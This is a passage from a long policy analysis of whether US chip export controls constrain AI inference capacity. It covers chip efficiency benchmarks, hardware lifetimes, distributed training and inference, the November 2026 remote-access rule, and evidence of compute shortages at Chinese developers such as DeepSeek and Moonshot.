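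Software also accounts for some of the gap. Wing reports that the same AMD chip, the MI355X, served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second in February and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 such improvements that programmers made using AgentX as a benchmark. Programmers work on the chips that customers are buying, so there may be ways to speed up the A100 that nobody has looked for. An actor that can't buy newer chips has more reason to look for them.

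### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026 because, according to its newsletter, inference can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests. Li developed the index, which expresses each chip's capacity on a fixed workload in GB300-equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies.

On the agentic workloads that Epoch AI modelled, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The links between chips account for part of this gap. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same silicon.

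The factor of 25 is a modelled estimate, but the measurements are broadly in line with it. Wccftech's per-chip and per-megawatt figures imply that a GB300 uses about 1.7 times as much power as an H200. At that ratio, Nvidia's factor of up to 15 per megawatt is equivalent to up to 26 per chip. The rough calculation above, based only on memory, gave a factor of 15 between the GB300 and the H100.

The amount of agentic work a stock of H100-equivalents can do therefore depends on which chips are in it. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents but does the agentic work of 25 H100s, so it does ten times as much for each H100-equivalent. If the country in the earlier example holds its 1 million H100-equivalents entirely in H100s, it can do as much agentic work as 40,000 GB300s, which would count as only 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received about 1.5 million GB300s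 by the end of 2025. By the index, those chips alone could do as much agentic work as 37 million H100s, although the world's entire stock was only 20 million H100-equivalents.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold over the year and 8-bit arithmetic capacity 2.6-fold, so agentic inference capacity per unit of arithmetic capacity had risen by about 77 percent. For agents, this is the opposite of what Somala expected from the slow growth of memory speed.

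Epoch AI's summary doesn't specify whether these growth rates refer to the installed stock or to the chips sold in a given period. The figure for arithmetic is consistent with either, since sales and the stock have been growing at similar rates.

If both figures describe the total stock of chips, a fleet that stops growing for a year, with no failures, ends up with 22 percent of the agentic inference capacity it would have had if it had kept pace with the stock, and 38 percent of the arithmetic capacity. If they describe sales, the result for inference depends on how fast sales had been growing. For example, if the inference capacity sold each year had been tripling before it rose 4.6-fold, the stock would have grown about 4.1-fold, and the fleet would have 25 percent of the inference capacity it would otherwise have had. In either case, old chips fall behind faster in agentic inference than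 in arithmetic.

A second year at the same rate would cut the share to 5 percent, but growth may well slow. Some of the recent increase probably came from the move to 72-chip racks, a one-time change that Vera Rubin does not repeat because it also links 72 chips. If growth were 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI expected in May before it had the index, a frozen fleet's share would be 29 percent after one year and 9 percent after two.

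The index applies to agents that use large models and keep long records. The disadvantage of old chips will grow much more slowly for someone who uses them to summarise short documents with a small model.

### How long old chips keep running

Chips leave the stock when they break or their owners switch them off. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 percent a year, and half would be gone after a little more than seven years. Technicians can fix many such faults by restarting or repairing the machine, so the permanent losses were surely lower.

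Chip failures reduce the number of fully working servers faster than the number of working chips. If each chip has a 9 percent chance of failing within a year, there is only a 47 percent chance that all eight in a server survive. A server with seven A100s has 560 gigabytes, which is barely enough for the trillion-parameter model, and most software is designed for eight. The owner can keep most of the fleet in use by repairing some broken servers with working chips from others. A country under a complete cutoff would need workshops and spare parts to do this at scale, but nothing that depends on the most advanced factories.

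The cost of electricity is rarely a reason to switch off a chip. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Denain and Wu assumed that an hour on such a chip was worth $1.50 to $3.00, at least 15 times as much. An owner who has already paid for the chip would do better to keep it running until the price of its output had fallen by more than 90 percent.

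Owners compare that price with the price of the same work on newer chips. Nvidia's figures imply that a token from an H200 costs up to ten times as much as one from a GB300, but most of that cost is the purchase of the chip, which the owner can't get back. An H100 that cost $34,000 and lasts five years costs $6,800 a year to own and about $900 to power, so electricity is about 12 percent of the total. If the share is similar for the H200, its owner spends about 1.2 times as much on electricity to produce another token as a buyer of GB300s spends on chips and electricity together. Old chips are therefore close to breaking even in the comparison that most favours new ones, and they do better on simpler work.

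An operator that has run out of power or space, however, should replace its H200s as soon as new chips arrive, even if the H200s still work and make money. In the test that Wccftech describes, one megawatt runs about 61,400 agents on GB300s and 2,600 on H200s. The operator might sell the H200s or move them to a site with spare power.

An actor under supply controls has no new chips on the way, so it gives up nothing by leaving its old ones in place and will probably retire them more slowly than it would have without controls. The general shortage, which has pushed up GPU rental prices, has the same effect elsewhere. The formula for the counterfactual share does not account for this slowdown because it treats the retirement rate as fixed. Slower retirement preserves more of the stock but has little effect on the share.

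### Cheap electricity and inefficient chips

David Manheim argued against policies on chip production partly on the grounds that, even if China stayed a generation behind, chips 25 percent as efficient would still be better for inference if electricity cost less than 25 percent as much. Data centres would therefore tend to end up where power is cheap.

Cheap electricity can offset a chip's inefficiency on the power bill. A chip that uses four times as much energy per token costs the same to power if electricity is a quarter of the price. But electricity is only about an eighth of the cost of owning and running a new chip. Suppose a country with power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour buys chips that cost as much and draw as much power as an H100 but produce a quarter of the output. It needs four of them to match one H100 elsewhere. Owning the four costs $27,200 a year and powering them costs about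 $900, against a total of $7,700 for the H100. Each token is therefore 3.6 times as expensive, and free electricity would only reduce that to 3.5. To be competitive, the inefficient chip would have to cost about a quarter as much to buy.

The claim is much stronger for chips already installed. Their owner has already paid for them and only has to consider running costs, so cheap power can keep an inefficient chip worth running for years longer. A country with abundant electricity also doesn't have to remove old chips to make room for new ones. These are good reasons to expect installed chips to stay in use for a long time, but they don't increase the number of chips installed.

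For agents, the estimate that the previous generation is a quarter as efficient is also too high. The H200 is one generation older than the GB300, and in measurements the GB300 produced 15 and 24 times as many tokens per megawatt. If owners of GB300s paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, owners of H200s would need to pay about half a cent, or a third of a cent, to spend the same on electricity per token. With small models and short requests, where memory speed is the limit, old chips use about as much energy per token as new ones, so Manheim's condition is easy to meet.

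Under a supply control, a country usually runs out of chips before it runs out of electricity, as a commenter on Manheim's post objected. Manheim was thinking of a longer period, in which a country makes large numbers of its own inferior chips, and cheap power would help it run them. But by the index, the country would need 2.5 million chips like the H100 to match 100,000 GB300s on agentic work. Those chips would draw more than 3 gigawatts, compared with about 0.2 gigawatts for the GB300s.

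## Whether scattered chips can do the work

The fourth premise of the case against supply controls, that scattered chips are good enough for inference, is mostly true. Each copy of a large model needs a group of chips close together, but the group is small by data-centre standards, and separate groups don't need to be connected. Most of the work in reinforcement learning can be spread out in the same way, while pre-training is still better suited to a few big sites. The premise matters for chip controls mainly because a company can use chips in another country over a network. The US government began to regulate such remote use in November 2026.

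### The smallest group that can run a model

Chips that run one copy of a model together constantly exchange data. The model does its calculation in stages called layers. In a common arrangement, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips combine their results about twice per layer before continuing. A model with 60 layers then needs about 120 exchanges for every token. Inside a server, an exchange might take ten microseconds, so 120 exchanges add about a millisecond. Between two cities 1,000 kilometres apart, a signal takes 5 milliseconds each way, so 120 exchanges take at least 0.6 seconds and the model would generate fewer than two tokens a second.

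An operator could lose less time by putting the first 30 layers in one city and the last 30 in the other. Each token then makes a single round trip, which adds 10 milliseconds. In 2022, volunteers in the Petals project ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in roughly this way. They used consumer graphics cards connected over the internet and got about one token a second. An operator with enough chips in one place will do much better by keeping each copy of the model together.

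The number of chips that takes depends mainly on the model's size. The table assumes that the operator stores each parameter in 4 bits and, for the larger models, uses chips in the quantities servers usually contain.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | Smallest practical group of H100s | Smallest practical group of GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | under 15 GB | 1 | 1 |
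| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | about 60 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 16 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 | 8 |

The smallest model also runs on a good gaming card. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but even a model several times larger than Kimi K3 would need only about 100 H100s. A country with a million H100s in complete servers could load about 125,000 copies of Kimi K2.6, or 42,000 of Kimi K3, without connecting any copy to another.

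A model can usually run on fewer chips than it needs to run efficiently. DeepSeek's minimum set-up for serving its V3 model, as described in late 2024, used 32 H800s to read requests and 320 to write answers. Spreading the parameters over so many chips meant that each chip had only a small share of them to read and more memory left for users' conversations. Isolated eight-chip servers miss most of this benefit, which is partly why a 72-chip rack gets so much more out of each chip. But 352 chips is still a small data centre, so an owner with fifty sites of a thousand chips each loses very little by scattering them, while an owner with thousands of isolated servers may lose most of the capacity that the same chips would have had together.

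### Samples, agents and long chains of reasoning

Separate attempts at a problem can easily run at different sites because the sites exchange only text. A token is about four characters long, so an agent that writes 25 tokens a second produces about 100 bytes a second. A million such agents together would produce less than a gigabit a second, which one good office connection can carry. The operator only sends out the problem and collects the answers, so a delay of a tenth of a second across an ocean makes no difference to a task that takes an hour.

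Agents can also cooperate over such connections. Those working on the same program exchange code and messages, rarely more than a few megabytes. Search methods that drop weak lines of reasoning need more coordination because they have to compare unfinished lines. But the comparison needs only each line's text or a score, so the lines can run at different sites as long as each runs for a minute or so between comparisons.

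Moving an agent in the middle of a task is harder. The record of a 128,000-token task is half a megabyte of text, but its stored context is 4.5 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. Sending the stored context takes 36 seconds over a gigabit connection. The new site could instead reprocess the text, which takes about 18 seconds on eight A100s. Operators can avoid most of these delays by keeping each agent where it started and sending new agents to sites with spare capacity.

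Chips elsewhere don't speed up a single long chain of reasoning. A hundred servers can run a hundred chains at once, but each chain still takes as long as it would on one server. This is a weakness in the premise, because McFadyen and colleagues found that several newer models do better on very hard mathematics with one long run than with many short ones. A long chain needs one fast group of chips, and a single new rack is enough, even in a remote valley.

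### Rollouts made far from the trainer

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate rollouts can be thousands of kilometres from the chips that adjust the parameters. Suppose the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model learns from 1,000 rollouts at a time, each 5,000 tokens long. If the software sends 8 bytes per token, to record the token and how likely the model was to choose it, the batch is 40 megabytes. The updated parameters sent back to the chips generating rollouts are 100 gigabytes, which take 80 seconds to arrive over a 10-gigabit connection and 13 minutes over a 1-gigabit one.

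The distant chips keep generating rollouts with the old parameters until the new ones arrive, so the trainer learns from attempts by a version of the model that is a few updates old. The software can partly correct for this by comparing how likely the old and new versions were to write each token, and limiting the influence of tokens where they differ a lot. This works well if the delay is a few updates, but the longer delays of a very slow connection make learning less stable.

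Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 in this way in 2025. Contributors around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines, and a central group of chips updated the model. INTELLECT-2 was small compared with frontier models, but the traffic grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. For a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, each update would be 500 gigabytes and take about seven minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

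In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, generating rollouts took about 70 percent of the chip time. An actor with 100,000 equally fast chips could put 30,000 in one well-connected cluster and leave the other 70,000 scattered. The actor would have to send a copy of the model to every site, which gives thieves more places to steal it from. That is a serious problem for a company that keeps its model secret, but not for one that publishes its parameters.

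### Training across several sites

Pre-training is harder to divide because the groups of chips normally exchange their corrections after every step. For the imaginary model, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If computing a step takes 5 seconds and the sites have a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the exchange takes 160 seconds, and the chips are idle 97 percent of the time.

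DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy for up to several hundred steps, and the software then merges the changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites compute for about 42 minutes and then wait for less than three, so they spend only 6 percent of their time waiting. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and the merged model may learn somewhat less from the same text. Each site also needs enough memory to train the whole model, typically about 16 bytes per parameter. That is 1.6 terabytes for the imaginary model, or at least 20 H100s, and about 45 terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K3, or at least 560 H100s.

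Runs over the ordinary internet have grown quickly from a low base. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers on three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. It used around 20 participants at a time, each with eight B200s, and the chips computed for about 94 percent of the time. (These percentages measure only how little time the chips lost to communication. Their speed while computing was still well below the peak.)

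Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is a thousand times as high. Much of that gap exists because Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while the largest training clusters have more than 100,000. Still, a method that works with 20 small groups may lose more efficiency with hundreds of large ones, and these projects don't show how much.

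Frontier developers spread training differently, across a few very large sites joined by expensive links. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. A country with plenty of fibre could do the same with chips it already has. This would help most if the chips were in a few large groups, and least if they were in the small, disconnected clusters that Chinese firms assembled in 2023.

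### Large data centres and government oversight

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that training a model in one place takes so much electricity that a site may need its own large power plant. Governments can therefore offer developers faster approval of power plants in return for some influence over what they do. If most growth goes into inference, Ord expects that developers will be able to spread out their chips and will need this favour less. Governments will also find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres.

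Developers have so far kept building enormous sites. A large site can switch between training and serving customers, which is useful to a developer that does both. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents on one Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, out of a total that was probably somewhat over a million. xAI had 550,000 in two data centres in Memphis and perhaps 100,000 elsewhere. Watching the biggest sites would therefore have revealed a good deal about these two companies, but much less about the rest of the world's chips.

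### Who uses the installed stock

The five leading developers probably had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent. Cloud companies that serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers may have used up to another 5 percent. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, and their frontier laboratories probably had roughly half of that, or about 15 percent of the total. If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, at least 8 million were probably being used for other purposes.

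Some of those chips ran systems that recommend videos or select advertisements. By outside estimates, Meta's compute was split about evenly between such systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Other chips were used by smaller developers, or for running open-weight models, generating images, or research in biology and robotics. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which provides Gemini to companies and rents chips to outsiders. So some of the 8 million chips were already running language models.

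An operator can move much of this capacity to other uses without installing new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI gave up nearly half of the capacity it had at the end of 2025. If all the money were for Colossus 1, an hour on one H100-equivalent would cost $5.70, roughly two to four times what Denain and Wu assumed. The true price must be lower because the deal also includes chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

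Other capacity would be slower or more expensive to redirect. Cloud customers have contracts. Meta earns money by using its chips for recommendations, so someone would have to offer it more than those recommendations bring in. Google's and Amazon's chips also need different software from Nvidia's. Even so, a quarter of the 8 million H100-equivalents would be 2 million, more than OpenAI had.

A country under supply controls can expand its frontier capacity without new chips by redirecting the ones it has, but only until all of them are used for frontier models. Suppose it raises the share of its stock used for these models from a tenth to half. Its frontier capacity grows fivefold, as much as it would in about 21 months if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year. After that, redirection can at most double it again. Rivals can redirect chips too, and the market is already pushing them to do so. Epoch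 AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years.

### Renting chips in another country

Most of the 8 million H100-equivalents outside the leading developers are not in China, so a Chinese company can use them only through remote access. For inference, this works almost as well as having the chips in China, because the traffic is text and the delay is short. For training, the company can rent a whole cluster and send its data there. Remote access is probably the most useful form of dispersion for an actor under supply controls, because the actor can use the latest chips without assembling old servers or smuggling new ones.

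The US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in another country could therefore rent out chips to a customer who would have needed a licence to import them. The bureau took a small step towards restricting remote access in January 2026. It made its review of certain chip exports to China less strict, but the text in the Federal Register requires buyers to screen for remote users whom the rules bar from access.

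The November rule goes much further. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

### What the remote-access rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore included. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and officials will decide applications case by case.

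Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A GB300 scores about 60,000 because of its high speed with 4-bit numbers, so about 200 of them, or a little under three racks, are enough.

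The rule's summary says the restrictions will make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. The text later refers to computing power for "training or running" them, and the licence requirement does not distinguish between the two. The only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, which the bureau considers less of a threat to national security.

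The threshold restricts training much more than inference. On 760 H100s, pre-training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model would take seven and a half months, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 50 years. By the earlier memory calculation, the same chips could run roughly 3,000 long agent tasks at once with Kimi K2.6, and 200 GB300s could run about 12,000. Because the threshold limits arithmetic rather than memory, it allows several times as much agentic inference on new chips as on old ones.

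A company that wants more inference could try to rent just under the limit in many places. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. One operator that spreads a customer's requests over ten sites would probably have to count them together. It is less clear whether the definition would cover ten unrelated operators, each running separate copies of the model. About 130 rentals just under the limit would total about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That capacity could serve users well, though it would be almost useless for a large training run.

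The exception for recommender systems creates another difficulty, because a company can run its recommendations on rented chips abroad and free its chips at home for language models. Operators may also struggle to tell the two uses apart. Epoch AI notes that the systems that select posts on Instagram are large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

### A control on use, enforced through supply

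Other parts of the rule are ordinary supply controls. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States, and foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip design is exempt. The remote-access provision covers chips that are already running as well as new shipments. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. This restricts who may use the chips without changing how many exist or where they are.

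The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Shipments already on their way get 30 days under certain conditions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Under the text, existing providers who miss the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions". The government is threatening to withhold new chips to influence what owners do with the chips they already have. This should work well on a cloud company that plans to triple its capacity, but much less well on an owner who doesn't intend to buy more. The bureau's legal position may also be open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions about the status of earlier deployments significant but contestable.

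Suppliers and data-centre operators reacted to the rule within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If they succeed, the rule will have moved part of the installed stock to other users without taking it out of service. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

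## What supply controls have done to inference capacity in China

China is the obvious place to test the argument about installed chips, because American chip controls on the country are four years old and Chinese developers serve some of the world's most popular open-weight models. If inference capacity depends on the chips already installed, Chinese companies should have kept serving users comfortably after the controls began. If it depends on the supply of new chips, they should have run short early, perhaps before their training suffered. The first prediction looked fairly good until early 2025. The second has looked better since the middle of 2026, although American controls are not the only reason chips are scarce in China.

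### The size of the stock

Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. A tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about the same total. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts.

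More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao (2026) cites in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times. That is about 350 users for each H100-equivalent, and training and research need the same chips.

China has never faced a complete cutoff. Huawei's production, legal sales of weaker Nvidia chips, smuggling and rentals abroad put it much closer to the leaky case in the earlier table.

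China is further behind the United States in the size of its largest data centres than in total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap hinders training much more than inference.

### The H20 and limits drawn around training

The first American limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, because large training runs need both. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. The October 2023 rules closed that gap by restricting chips mainly by arithmetic speed, but they set no limit on memory speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but larger and faster memory.

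| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,980 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,980 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, as announced in 2025 | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The H20 is better than the H100 at some kinds of inference because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. According to Somala, the H20's peak output is 20 percent higher, and its delay between tokens is 25 percent shorter when few people are using it. He cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. A million H20s equal only 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but they have as much memory as 1.2 million H100s. Estimates of China's stock based on arithmetic speed therefore understate how much inference these chips can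 do.

H20s are less impressive when they have to handle both reading and writing for agents. By the earlier calculation for long agent tasks on Kimi K2.6, eight H20s have enough memory for about 60 agents, twice as many as eight H100s. But the H20 reads new input about as slowly as an A100. Suppose each agent reads 6,000 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes. In each 40-second turn, eight H20s then need about 1.6 seconds to read each agent's new input, compared with 0.2 seconds for eight H100s. When the same chips do both the reading and the writing, the H20s can keep up with perhaps 13 agents, while the H100s can still handle about 30.

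An operator can get around this by having faster chips process the requests and H20s generate the answers. Chinese companies that had stocked up on H800s in 2023 were well placed to do this, so each H20 was worth more to them than to a buyer with no existing chips.

Somala argued that the H20 should be banned because limits designed to slow training had left China free to build up inference capacity. He added that Chinese developers were unusually good at efficient inference. In his example, a country with a fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference as its rival. The efficiency claim is the weaker part of his argument. His figure comes from comparing the costs of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek published the methods behind R1, so American developers could use them too.

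The usual argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps the country dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) attributes this view to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others, who argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Phillips-Robins (2025), explains that the sales are supposed to draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, which would lose the revenue and feedback they need to improve their products.

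Phillips-Robins objects that Beijing's drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the American restrictions on AI chips. The Chinese government had already signalled that it would make companies keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips to fill the gaps. In that case, American chip sales add to China's stock without taking many sales from Huawei.

The argument from dependence is also weaker because chips last for years. If the United States stopped selling to China, China would lose future shipments but could keep running the chips it already had. Dependence therefore gives the United States influence over how fast China's capacity grows, but very little over the capacity China already has.

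In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or link speed, which brought inference hardware explicitly under the controls. It allowed sales again that summer, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

A ban on finished chips does not stop Huawei from making its own, but Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Lennart Heim expected the memory restriction to hurt deployment more than training because, he told ChinaTalk, a model in use needs more memory for the attention mechanism, which looks back over earlier tokens.

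If Huawei could get 64 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in a year, it could make a million chips with 64 gigabytes each or half a million with 128. The million chips would have twice as much computing power for training, but both sets would have the same total memory and so could hold about the same number of long agent tasks. Making more processors can therefore partly offset a memory shortage in training, but it helps much less with this kind of inference.

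Two developments have probably made the memory controls less effective than they first looked. DeepSeek's V4 models store about a tenth as much data during a long task as V3.2 did, so the same amount of memory can support much more work. Huawei has also developed its own high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025 it announced two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is mainly for processing prompts, while the 950DT has faster memory and is for generating answers and training. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but faster memory, so its design favours inference, though less strongly than the H20's does.

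The United States is reportedly considering further limits on sales of AI memory and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026).

### The H200, from approval to halt

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Phillips-Robins argued that which chips China could buy mattered far less than how many. He said a few hundred thousand would help the companies that got them but leave the United States with a large lead, while several million could threaten that lead. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without export limits China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year and the American advantage in installed compute would fall from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold.

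The upper end of that range is easier to believe. According to Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, the United States had about seven times as much compute as China at the end of 2025. Two million H200s would roughly double China's stock, but even if the United States added nothing, it would still have between three and four times as much. The general point about quantity is still right, and it applies to inference at least as much as to training, because each additional batch of chips adds output.

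Phillips-Robins expected the administration to release the chips slowly and use each shipment as leverage. The chips did arrive slowly, but largely because of Beijing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that after the United States moved to case-by-case licensing in January, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also imposed a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its reliance on American technology. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

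Those 600,000 chips would have increased the stock China had at the end of 2025 by about 30 percent. They could fill 75,000 eight-chip servers, each with enough memory for a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At least for these chips, the limit on China's inference capacity in late 2026 was its own government's policy.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. At the end of the month the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures.

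The halt affects inference directly. Industry analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that companies that had intended to use H200s for inference would have to revise their plans. He expected that a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips.

### From spare chips to rationing

At the end of 2024, GPU rental prices in China were reportedly low, and there was little sign that Chinese companies lacked chips for inference. A few months later, DeepSeek showed how much a small stock of chips could do when it disclosed that it was serving its V3 and R1 models, then popular around the world, on an average of about 1,800 H800s, which generated 168 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek reportedly had about eleven times as many older A100s, yet it stopped selling credit to developers for nearly three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of server capacity. It moved chips from serving to research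 at night, so the number of users it could serve depended partly on how it divided its chips between the two.

This is probably the best Chinese evidence that the installed stock of chips is enough, but it dates from when most people used these models for chat. DeepSeek's chips then processed fewer than four input tokens for each output token. By late 2026, its requests averaged 98,000 input tokens.

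Signs of shortage became much more common in the summer of 2026. In May, DeepSeek had started a price war by making a 75 percent discount on its V4 models permanent. By 30 June it had announced higher prices at busy times, with V4 Pro at $1.77 per million output tokens, Jiang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. A larger increase followed in August, when the price of a million tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak times, according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The off-peak price was half the new peak price, but still more than twice the old price.

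DeepSeek's peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). These are ordinary office hours. An operator that can't add chips fast enough has good reason to move work into the evening, when some of its machines would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek may have just wanted more revenue, but a company with plenty of spare chips would be taking a risk by charging daytime customers nearly five times as much during a price war.

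In July another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand was close to the limits of its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found the model noticeably slower than its leading American rivals.

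Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge in demand, but that the main reason for the pause in new subscriptions was probably that it hadn't foreseen how popular its model would be (ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026, an Associated Press report). New models often strain their developers' capacity, so such a pause doesn't prove a national shortage.

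Still, the case fits Heim's 2024 suggestion that controls might affect deployment first. Moonshot had trained a model that beat the leading American ones on some tests, but it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use it. A company in the United States that runs out of chips can usually buy or rent more if it is willing to pay, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Moonshot promised to add capacity as fast as it could, but it had fewer places to buy it.

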